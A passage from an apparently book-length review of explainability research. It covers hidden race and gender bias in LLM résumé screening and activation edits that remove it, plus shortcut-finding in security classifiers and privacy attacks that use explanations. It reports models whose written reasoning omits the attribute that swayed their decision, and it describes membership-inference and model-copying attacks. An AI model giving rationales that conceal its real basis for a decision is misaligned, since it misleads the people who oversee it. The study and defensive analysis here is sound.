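The researchers searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a statistically significant bias. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can produce longer reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. In the condition they examined, it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

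One of these résumés described about twenty years of technical work, mostly in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model noted in its reasoning the lack of private-sector experience but called the skills transferable, and it answered yes. When the name was Todd Baker, the model praised the same experience, then gave the military background and the résumé's dated format as reasons to doubt that the candidate was in the top tier, and it answered no.

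Each explanation looks reasonable on its own. Most résumés contain grounds for and against an interview, so a model can write a plausible defense of either answer without mentioning what decided it. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more informative on tasks that a model can solve only by working through the steps, but screening a résumé isn't such a task. A manager who read only the rejection of Todd Baker would have no reason to suspect a problem. Comparing the two versions exposes it immediately, whereas reading a thousand more rejections one at a time would not help much.

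Models sometimes mention these attributes in their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a bias as unstated if the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the decisions that were reversed when the attribute changed. Many of the biases in their hiring test did not count as unstated because the reasoning cited race or gender more often than that. Even a remark that race was "not a factor" counted as citing it, so citing an attribute did not always mean admitting that it affected the decision. In a loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the reversed decisions.

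Arcuschin and colleagues' method also weakens the argument that people can only test for faults they already suspect. They gave a language model a small sample of the résumés and asked it which attributes might influence a decision. The model also wrote versions of each résumé with and without the attribute, and a statistical test checked whether the decisions changed. Besides effects of race and gender, the method found that one model, QwQ-32B, preferred Spanish speakers. Nobody had to examine the models' internals or suspect this preference beforehand. The method can still miss any attribute that the first model fails to propose.

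### Editing a direction

To correct the models internally, Karvonen and Marks looked for one direction in the activations for race and one for gender, using short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions instead of résumés. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations over all the text about one group, giving r₁, and did the same for the other group, giving r₂. The difference between the averages gives the direction:

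d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

u = d / |d|

Here σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate, and the division keeps coordinates that always vary a lot from dominating. Dividing by the length |d| makes u exactly one unit long. The position of any activation v along the direction is v · u, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. The midpoint between the two groups is

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

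and the correction moves every activation to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

While the model processes a résumé, the software makes this correction for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word or word fragment. The model's parameters stay the same, so an employer can switch the correction off for other work.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average is (4, 7) for texts about Black people and (1, 3) for texts about white people. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The group averages lie at positions 8 and 3 along this direction, and the midpoint is 5.5.

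Now suppose a résumé produces the activation (8, 4) with a Black-sounding name and (5, 0) with a white-sounding one. These also lie at positions 8 and 3, so the correction moves each of them 2.5 units towards the middle:

(8, 4) − 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.5, 2)

(5, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.5, 2)

The two versions are now the same, so the rest of the calculation must give the same answer for both. Real activations have thousands of coordinates and are less tidy. If the second one had been (5, 1), the correction would have moved it to (6.02, 2.36). The small difference from (6.5, 2) is at right angles to u, so the correction doesn't remove it, and it could still change a decision.

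A cruder method sets the position along the direction to zero. In the example, this would move both activations to (3.2, −2.4), far from where either group normally lies. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that this worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint disturbed those models less.

### What the correction achieved

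The correction requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on the four open models. An employer that rents GPT-4o or Claude over the internet could not apply it. These are the interview rates with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions, and the change in each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that they used to measure general ability:

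| Model | White / Black before | White / Black after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% / 46% | 33% / 33% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% / 59% | 67% / 67% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81% / 85% | 86% / 87% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79% / 81% | 80% / 79% | −0.5 points |

Across all the settings they tried, the remaining gap was usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

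Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. After the correction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction, up from 3.6, and men by 3.2 points under another. With so few résumés, some of this variation is probably noise, but an employer would use one instruction, not the average of four.

The table also shows that models can reach equal treatment in different ways. For Mistral, the correction removed the advantage of Black applicants and barely changed the rate for white applicants. For Gemma-3 12B, it raised both groups well above the favoured group's earlier rate. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted so many more applicants from both groups. An employer would have to check whether the additional candidates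 were worth interviewing. In simple prompts, where there was little bias to remove, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

In one test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, indicated Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory indicated white ones. Before the correction, the models favoured the Howard and Morehouse applicants by up to 7.6 points. The correction reduced the average gap to about 2 points or less, even though the researchers had built the directions from other texts. College affiliation can also suggest prestige or region, but a correction for race would probably not have reduced the gap this much if those had caused it.

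Deleting the name might be enough in simpler cases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found that deleting names removed almost all of the preference for women, but those résumés may have contained few other clues to gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines anonymised résumés in which hobbies, volunteering and languages could still reveal an applicant's gender or ethnicity. The case for editing activations is strongest for résumés like these, because an employer cannot delete every clue without deleting much of the résumé.

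In this study, the researchers used interpretability to make the correction, and a behavioural test to find the bias and confirm that the correction worked. They could not have learned from the existence of a race direction alone that adding Meta's culture statement produces a 12-point gap, or that the correction removes it. An employer that changed its model or prompt would need to run the paired comparison again.

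Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict bias from the models' internal features. The models with more features related to race or gender in simple prompts seemed to be the ones that became biased in realistic prompts. But they tested few models, could have run the analysis in many ways, and could not reliably predict which instructions would fail. They present this only as an idea for further research.

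### Whether the method works elsewhere

An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to remove race from activations was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, it roughly halved the bias in two smaller models but generalised poorly to prompts with different wording. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in steering, a related technique that adds a direction to the activations to push a model towards some behaviour. Even when steering works on average, it can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, and it often fails in settings unlike the one that supplied the direction. A correction that brings the average gap near zero may therefore still help some applicants and do nothing for others.

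Shan and Mueller (2025) tested more selective edits on Gemma-2 9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into many small features, then switched off those that seemed most responsible for a stereotype. For race and gender, this weakened the model's associations between groups and professions without making it worse at telling which group a name suggests. Switching off features chosen in the same way increased bias in the model's assumptions about how much education a job requires, while switching off features chosen by another method worked better. Shan and Mueller conclude that each type of bias needs its own intervention.

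An edit may also remove the mention of a group but leave the prejudice. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) analyses 47 sentences that a steered Gemma-3 4B model rewrote. The model turned "Boys are careless" into a statement that people of all genders lack awareness and responsibility, which extends the criticism to everyone. Five of the 47 sentences had this kind of fault.

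None of these studies repeats the résumé experiment, so they neither confirm nor refute its main result. They do make it unwise to assume the correction will work on a new model.

### Differences that stay inside the model

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias that does not appear in a model's outputs at all. They began with a direction for expertise. They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another set that a beginner might say. The direction e is the average activation for the expert sentences minus the average for the beginner sentences. The expertise score of a text is the position of its last activation along e:

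E = h · e / |e|

To check that this direction affects decisions, they steered three small open models while each assessed the same 111 résumés:

h′ = h + α e

A positive α pushes the activation towards "expert" and a negative one towards "beginner". The share of applicants that each model would hire changed as follows:

| Model | Towards beginner | No steering | Towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
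| Gemma-2 2B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41% | 95% | 99% |

The direction can change hiring decisions, but the models do not necessarily rely on it when they are not steered. Steering usually added or subtracted five times e, which is several times larger than the average difference between an expert and a beginner. Applicants whom Llama-3 rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller think the model relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

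Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals behind hiring differ between demographic groups even when hiring rates do not, but their appendix does not support this. It reports no significant differences by race or gender in either hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2 9B, the four groups' average expertise scores all lie between 67.0 and 67.3. The researchers also derived a second direction by comparing résumés that suited a job with ones that did not. Along that direction, Black applicants scored about 16.0 and white applicants about 15.4 in the same model, a difference not reported as significant in the appendix.

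The hiring experiment may also not have been sensitive enough to rule out bias in decisions. For the two Gemma models, the 95% confidence interval for each group's hiring rate is ±8 or 9 percentage points, so a comparison between groups could easily miss a gap of 4 points. The prompts also did not include a company's culture statement, and Karvonen and Marks had found little racial bias without such details.

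The evidence for hidden differences comes from another experiment, in which the models answered work-related questions from users who mentioned their own gender, race or income. Fuentes and Mueller compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers, expecting a model to write more simply for someone it represented as a beginner. In Gemma-2 2B, the scores were higher for users who said they were white or Black than for those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. In Gemma-2 9B, the scores were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading levels hardly changed with race or gender.

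However, the caption to these results reports no significant differences by gender or race, and it is unclear whether this covers the expertise scores, the reading levels or both. The paper also reports significant internal differences within particular occupations. Their direction varies with the model and the occupation, and some would appear by chance among so many comparisons. The clearest difference is that users who mentioned a high income generally got more complex answers than those who mentioned a low one, and an ordinary behavioural test would find this.

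Even a well-established internal difference is not obviously unfair if it never changes the decision an applicant gets. Some internal differences are also necessary, since a model that could not represent gender would have trouble using pronouns correctly. Fuentes and Mueller argue more convincingly that such a difference is a risk, because further training or an unusual prompt might turn it into a difference in behaviour. The effect of Meta's culture statement shows how little it can take to bring out a bias that simple tests missed. This risk is a good reason to run more behavioural tests on a model with such differences, but it does not establish that the model is already discriminating.

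### Erasing race and ignoring it

The earlier examples of lending and criminal justice showed that a rule can ignore group membership and still produce very unequal results. Moving activations to a midpoint goes further than hiding the applicant's name, because it also covers other clues to group membership, such as the applicant's college. But the results can still be very unequal, and a paired test cannot detect this.

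Suppose a model selects for interview exactly those applicants who have worked without a break for the last five years, and that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants meet this condition. Changing the name on a résumé never changes the decision, so the paired gap is zero. But if equal numbers of men and women apply, the model selects only two women for every three men. The correction could remove any information about gender that a career break carries, but the break would remain and still affect the decision.

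The fairness of that depends on whether an unbroken employment record predicts good work, and whether employers should penalise people for raising children even if it does. The activations and the paired résumés don't contain the answer. An employer would need to compare interview rates among its real applicants and, ideally, the later performance of the people it hired.

Some researchers use a more demanding standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group membership had changed too. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, apply it to a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. In one version, they change only the sensitive attribute, much as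 the résumé tests do. In the other, they ask a language model to change any other entries that would plausibly differ, then use the resulting pairs to find directions to edit. They report that this editing can improve counterfactual fairness across different prediction tasks.

The second version could take account of the career break, but only if someone decides that the break results from gender. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on such causal assumptions, which generally nobody can verify. Their method leaves that decision to a language model with eight billion parameters, which is a questionable way to settle a dispute about discrimination.

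### What highlighted words do to human reviewers

Many employers would have a person review the model's recommendations, but this may be a weak safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 participants followed a moderately biased résumé-screening system up to 90% of the time. Showing reviewers the words behind each recommendation might help.

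Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. The recommendations were right for eight biographies. The six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

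The researchers trained two simple models that gave the same recommendations for these 14 people. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". A third of the participants saw the job words highlighted by LIME, a third saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

| | No highlighting | Job words | Gendered words |
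|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rated fairness of the model, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants took professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports that participants who saw gendered words trusted the model less and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job words. But they overruled correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones. They labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers whether or not this was true, which halved the gap in the last row without making their decisions more accurate.

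Highlighting job words had the opposite effect on that gap. It made the recommendations look sound, and participants accepted the stereotyped mistakes more often than people who saw no explanation. The highlights were accurate, since the model did use those words, but job-related words can still produce errors that affect women more. Participants apparently took the absence of gendered words as evidence of fairness, which is the same mistake as taking a low attribution score for race as proof of equal outcomes.

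The participants were not recruiters, and the researchers had chosen biographies on which the model made stereotyped mistakes. A different kind of explanation may also work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, reports in its title that explanations about fairness itself help. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise recommend telling reviewers more than whether a model uses sensitive information. Their results also suggest that a vendor could easily mislead an employer by replacing gendered highlights with job-related ones. The same recommendations could then seem considerably fairer, and reviewers would correct fewer of the mistakes.

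## Security classifiers: what explanations show defenders and attackers

Unlike most people whom banks and employers assess, attackers try to defeat the models that security software uses. An intrusion detector monitors network traffic for attacks, and a malware detector separates harmful programs from harmless ones. Traditional detectors look for signatures, or patterns from known attacks, so they can miss an attack that nobody has catalogued. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) describes how machine learning became a normal part of intrusion detection as attacks evolved, and why analysts hesitate to trust alarms that nobody can explain.

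To train a detector, researchers collect examples of harmless and harmful activity, label them, and turn each one into numbers. For a network connection, the numbers might include its duration and the size of its packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The researchers then test the trained model on examples they held back.

### Why near-perfect scores can mislead

Many published detectors score above 99% on such tests. But realistic traffic is hard to obtain because it contains private communications and companies rarely share it, so many researchers train and test on the same few public data sets, some of them from small laboratory networks. If every attack in the laboratory came from the same block of internet addresses, a model can score almost perfectly by learning those addresses. The test will not reveal this shortcut, because its attacks came from the same addresses.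 The pneumonia model passed its tests for a similar reason.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common errors in 30 papers from leading security conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Every paper had at least three. A fifth of the papers had shortcuts of this kind in their data. Other errors included unreliable labels, training on information that would not have been available at the time, and failing to check whether a simpler method would work as well.

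Some papers also chose misleading measures of success. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless connections. If 100 of 100,000 connections are attacks, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, 99% of its alarms would be real.

Arp and colleagues recommend using explanations to look for shortcuts, though they acknowledge that these methods have limitations. They also advise researchers to define in advance what a detector should respond to, because the same pattern may be a fault for one purpose and a valid signal for another.

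### Extracting a tree from a black box

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, followed this approach with a tool called Trustee. It takes a trained model and a data set, usually the training data, and produces a small decision tree that imitates the model:

1. Run the model on the data and replace the original labels with the model's outputs.
2. Draw a random sample, fit a decision tree to part of it, and compare the tree with the model on the rest.
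3. Add the cases on which they disagree to the data again, with the model's outputs as labels, so that later trees give them more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 and keep the tree that agrees best with the model.
5. Prune this tree to the few branches that cover the most cases.
6. Repeat the whole procedure and choose the tree that agrees most often with the other finished trees.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30%, 50 rounds of steps 2 and 3, ten branches, and ten repetitions of the whole procedure. The repetition protects against an unlucky sample. In 50 separate runs on one detector without it, a few of the trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

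For classifiers, they measure fidelity with the F1 score, treating the model's outputs as the correct answers. For a single class, such as "attack", this is

F1 = 2 × (cases flagged by both) / (cases flagged by the tree + cases flagged by the model)

If the model flags 100 connections and the tree flags 90, including 81 that the model also flagged, the score is 162/190, or 0.85. A score of 1 means that the tree and the model always agree, even if both are wrong.

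Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published uses of machine learning whose code and data were public. Not all were attack detectors.

| Task | Fidelity of the tree | Problem they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs) | 1.00 | Shortcut |
| Detect Heartbleed attacks | 0.99 | Fails on unfamiliar traffic |
| Detect several kinds of malicious traffic | 0.99 | Accidental patterns in the data |
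| Detect unusual traffic | 0.99 | Fails on unfamiliar traffic |
| Identify a computer's operating system | 0.99 | May fail on unfamiliar traffic |
| Identify types of internet-connected device | 0.99 | Probable shortcut |
| Choose the quality of streamed video | 0.99 | May fail on unfamiliar traffic |

### The VPN tree

A VPN sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection. The model in the first case was a neural network that took in the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The extracted tree used only three of the bytes, yet it reproduced every one of the network's decisions on the test data:

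| Byte 49 | Second condition | Decision | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or less | Byte 43 is above 1 | VPN | 32% |
| 17 or less | Byte 43 is 0 or 1 | Not VPN | 1% |
| Above 17 | Byte 47 is 251 or less | Not VPN | 66% |
| Above 17 | Byte 47 is above 251 | VPN | 1% |

To interpret the tree, Jacobs and colleagues had to find out what those bytes meant. Every non-VPN recording included an Ethernet header, a block of data containing the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked this header, so the rest of their data was in a different position.

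In most VPN recordings, byte 49 was therefore the code for the type of internet traffic, which was always 6 or 17 in this data set. In the other recordings, it was part of the sending machine's hardware address. In one VPN session, for example, byte 49 was 17 and byte 43 was 56, so the tree classifies the session as VPN. In one non-VPN session, byte 49 was 54 and byte 47 was 172, so the tree classifies it as non-VPN. Two machines that produced non-VPN traffic happened to have addresses with a low number at byte 49, and the test of byte 43 corrects for them.

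None of this relates to how a VPN works. Someone who knew the file format could see that at once, but no one could have learned it from the accuracy figures.

Jacobs and colleagues then altered the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble non-VPN traffic. If the neural network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN session. Instead, its performance did not change:

| Bytes altered | The network's average F1 score |
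|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network could evidently use other bytes that carried the same information, and it failed only when the researchers altered a large block of them. The tree matched the network on all the recorded traffic, but as with the two insurance trees, this did not guarantee that they would agree on other data. Nor did it mean that the tree described how the network worked. The tree did show the researchers where to look, and altering the data then confirmed that the network depended heavily on the start of the file.

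### Detectors that failed on new traffic

The second model in the study was a random forest trained on a popular data set with 13 kinds of attack. The quarter of the data held back for testing contained 680,000 examples of one kind but only three of Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software. The attacker sends a server a short message but overstates the message's length, and a vulnerable server fills out its reply with whatever is in its memory.

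The full extracted tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, so Jacobs and colleagues pruned it to three branches. The first split separated Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest reply, a sensible clue. When they removed that input, the tree relied on the total time between the server's packets instead. In the recordings, the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close it, and the random forest detected none of them.

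The new attacks still produced large replies, so a detector that followed the first split of the tree should have caught them. The pruned tree was again an incomplete account of the model. The new attacks, which the researchers designed after seeing the second clue, exposed the failure.

The third model used 4,480 inputs, each a single bit from the start of a connection, and scored 0.999. The tree relied on a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. Its starting value depends on the sender's operating system, and it falls as the packet crosses networks. In the recordings, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter could be used to tell them apart. Removing the most useful inputs and retraining did not solve the problem, as the model still scored 0.990 with only one field of optional settings left.

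Jacobs and colleagues tested the original model on traffic from their university's network, where its average score was 0.282. It missed every attempt to overwhelm a server with traffic. The labels came from another intrusion detector and may contain errors, but those errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop. The test showed, without any explanation of the model, that the detector was useless on that network, and the tree helped to show why. For example, the model had learned to recognise port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open connections, by the absence of a second packet, but most port scans on the university network had one.

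In a 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, the same team (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues) extended the list to nine models from eight papers. They judged none of them credible and traced every problem to the training data. The two newest were large models pretrained on network traffic. The team had searched informally for papers with near-perfect results that they could reproduce, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common such faults are. They also suggest that an odd-looking rule may sometimes be a genuine discovery, which experts could learn from after checking it.

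Jacobs and colleagues state that finding no fault in Trustee's tree does not mean the model is trustworthy, and that the method depends on an expert who knows the subject well. Their paper does not test whether network operators would find the same faults.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image in one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

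To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the shortcut's class, and clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared heat maps from faulty and clean models, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. These are the results for two heat map methods on the bone-age models with the hospital tag:

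| Comparison | Plain gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean models' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 |

As the first row shows, the maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But they also highlighted it when the model did not, and plain gradients did so almost as strongly. An engineer could therefore reject a sound model. All the heat map methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

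The last row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. The guided backpropagation maps of the two models looked alike, so they would give little warning. The gradient maps had a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb. But an engineer rarely has a clean model for comparison, and a difference between two maps does not show what caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which builds on this work, claims in its subtitle that some post hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts after all.

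Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew which shortcuts to look for and others did not. These are the median ratings for faulty models, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
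| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but their rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting the model. Only participants who knew what to look for and saw concept scores rejected the faulty models. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on a concept the user has chosen, so they can reveal reliance on the hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

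The two studies differ partly because they examined different data. Trustee summarised each model's behaviour on data that contained the shortcut, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' comparison for unknown shortcuts used only images without it. A heat map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight the tag. Planted backdoors pose the same difficulty when the trigger is absent. An engineer who inspected maps of the original training images would have a better chance of noticing the tag, though perhaps not the blur.

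The form of the explanation also matters. A rule such as "byte 49 is 17 or less" is precise, and published standards define what that byte should contain. A heat map shows where the model is sensitive but not what it detects there. The network researchers also knew their subject, expected to find problems, and could retrain models and generate new attacks. As with the asthma rule, prior knowledge helped them notice an odd pattern.

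Jacobs and colleagues showed that experts can use explanations to find real faults, but could not count the faults the experts missed. Adebayo and colleagues could count misses because they had planted the shortcuts themselves, but only for image models and the explanation methods they chose. Explanations seem useful for raising suspicions when the inputs have clear meanings and the reader knows the field, but a clean-looking heat map is poor evidence that a model is sound.

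### Inferring who was in the training data

An explanation that helps a defender can also help an attacker. The content moderators used attribution to find ways of fooling their own model, and a determined troll could do the same. Explanations can also reveal private information about people in the training data.

In membership inference, an outsider who already has someone's record tries to learn whether a model was trained on it. If the model was trained on patients from a psychiatric clinic, finding that the record was used reveals that the person was a patient there. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether explanations make this easier. It mainly studied gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly.

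Training tends to push a model's decision boundary, the line between one answer and another, away from the training examples. Far from the boundary, small changes to the inputs barely affect the output, so the gradients are small. Small gradients therefore suggest that a record may have been in the training data. Shokri and colleagues tested this on sets in which half the records had been used for training, so random guessing would be right half the time.

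| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The models for diabetic patients and census incomes did about as well on new records as on training records, so they had memorised little that could leak. The photograph models had memorised a good deal, but their gradients varied so much from image to image that membership was hard to detect. Even where the method worked, combining the explanation with the model's prediction revealed no more than the better of the two alone. The extra risk is therefore greatest when a service gives an answer and an explanation but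 no probabilities.

Attacks using explanations from LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues tested LIME only on small samples because it is slow. They suspect that both methods leak less because they run the model on artificial inputs unlike the training data, which may also make the explanations less faithful. They argue that if a model has memorised its training records, a good explanation should reflect that, which would mean these methods leak less because their explanations are flawed.

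Explanations that present influential training examples are much riskier, because they show people's records directly. In some data sets with many inputs, Shokri and colleagues recovered almost all the training records from such explanations. Unusual records influence a model more, so minorities were at particular risk. The insurer's plan to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium might have exposed those customers' records.

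### Copying a model from its explanations

A company may keep a model secret for commercial reasons, or because people who know how it works can evade it. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that gradient explanations can undermine this secrecy. The simplest case is a linear model:

score = 3 × (first input) − 2 × (second input)

Its gradient is (3, −2) for every case, and those numbers are the entire model. A single explanation gives it away.

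For a neural network with one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues proved under certain assumptions that the number of explanations needed grows roughly as h × log h, however many inputs there are. With ordinary outputs alone, it grows at least as fast as h times the number of inputs. They also trained copies of several image classifiers:

| Original model | Examples needed with gradients | Examples needed with ordinary outputs |
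|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same kind of network, small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger photograph classifiers, gradients reduced the number of examples needed to copy the model only about tenfold, and they helped less when the copy had a different design from the original. Smoothing the gradients made almost no difference. SmoothGrad thus resisted membership inference in one study but exposed the model to copying in the other. Whether an explanation method is safe depends on what it is supposed to protect.

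The experiments assumed a service that returns complete gradients on request, far more than a refused borrower receives. But *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of such attacks, describes similar results for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change to their data would have changed the outcome. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation for credit decisions. Each counterfactual reveals a point close to the model's decision boundary. In one experiment on census data, 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Another study recovered some decision trees exactly. A website that explains unlimited hypothetical applications could reveal a great deal about the model, though a single letter to one applicant reveals little.

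Oksuz and colleagues also point out that an explanation can expose the data of the person who receives it. In a linear model, for example, the common form of SHAP gives each input a score equal to its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Anyone who has the scores, weights and averages can therefore calculate the person's data. Researchers have demonstrated approximate versions of this attack on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. It can work even if the person was not in the training data, so a stored explanation can be as sensitive as the application itself.

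### What defences cost

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. Each defence protects something different:

| Defence | What it can protect | What it can leave exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect training | Membership in the training data | The model, and the data of the person asking | Can substantially reduce accuracy and explanation quality |
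| Clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations | Membership | The model | Less precise explanations |
| Adding privacy protection to counterfactuals | The model | Explanations that attackers work out for themselves | Less useful advice |
| Limits on queries | The model, in part | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts | Fewer explanations for honest users |
| Access controls and deletion of stored explanations | The data of the person asking | Explanations that people share themselves | Little effect on explanation quality |

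Altering explanations to protect against attacks sometimes makes them only slightly less useful. In one study in the review, clipping, masking and noise reduced membership leaks by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In another study, a simple alteration to the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than 0.7 percentage points. An alteration that looks large to a person may still leave enough information for an attacker, and enough noise to stop the attack may make the explanation worthless.

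Many of these studies also exaggerate the danger by changing several things at once. Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring the extra risk as

extra leakage = attacker's success with the explanation − the same attacker's success without it

One group reported a strong membership attack based on heat maps, but a version of the attack that didn't use explanations also improved considerably on older methods. Withholding explanations offers only partial protection, because attackers can use methods such as LIME to produce their own from a model's outputs.

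How much openness is safe also depends on what people can do with it. A court risks little by publishing a short rule about age and past offences, because a defendant cannot change either. But someone who reads an intrusion detector's rules can rewrite the next attack to avoid them. Organisations can reduce this risk by limiting detailed explanations to their own engineers and trusted auditors, who already have access to the model and data that Trustee needs. Secrecy also harms security, though, by making detectors harder for outsiders to examine. Most published network detectors cannot be fully reproduced from public materials, and Jacobs and colleagues could examine the VPN and Heartbleed detectors only because the code and data were public.

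## Searching models for planted backdoors

A backdoor is a fault that someone plants in a model on purpose, unlike the faults in those network detectors, which arose by accident from the training data. An attacker might supply some of the training data, train the model for a customer, or alter a finished model before others download it.

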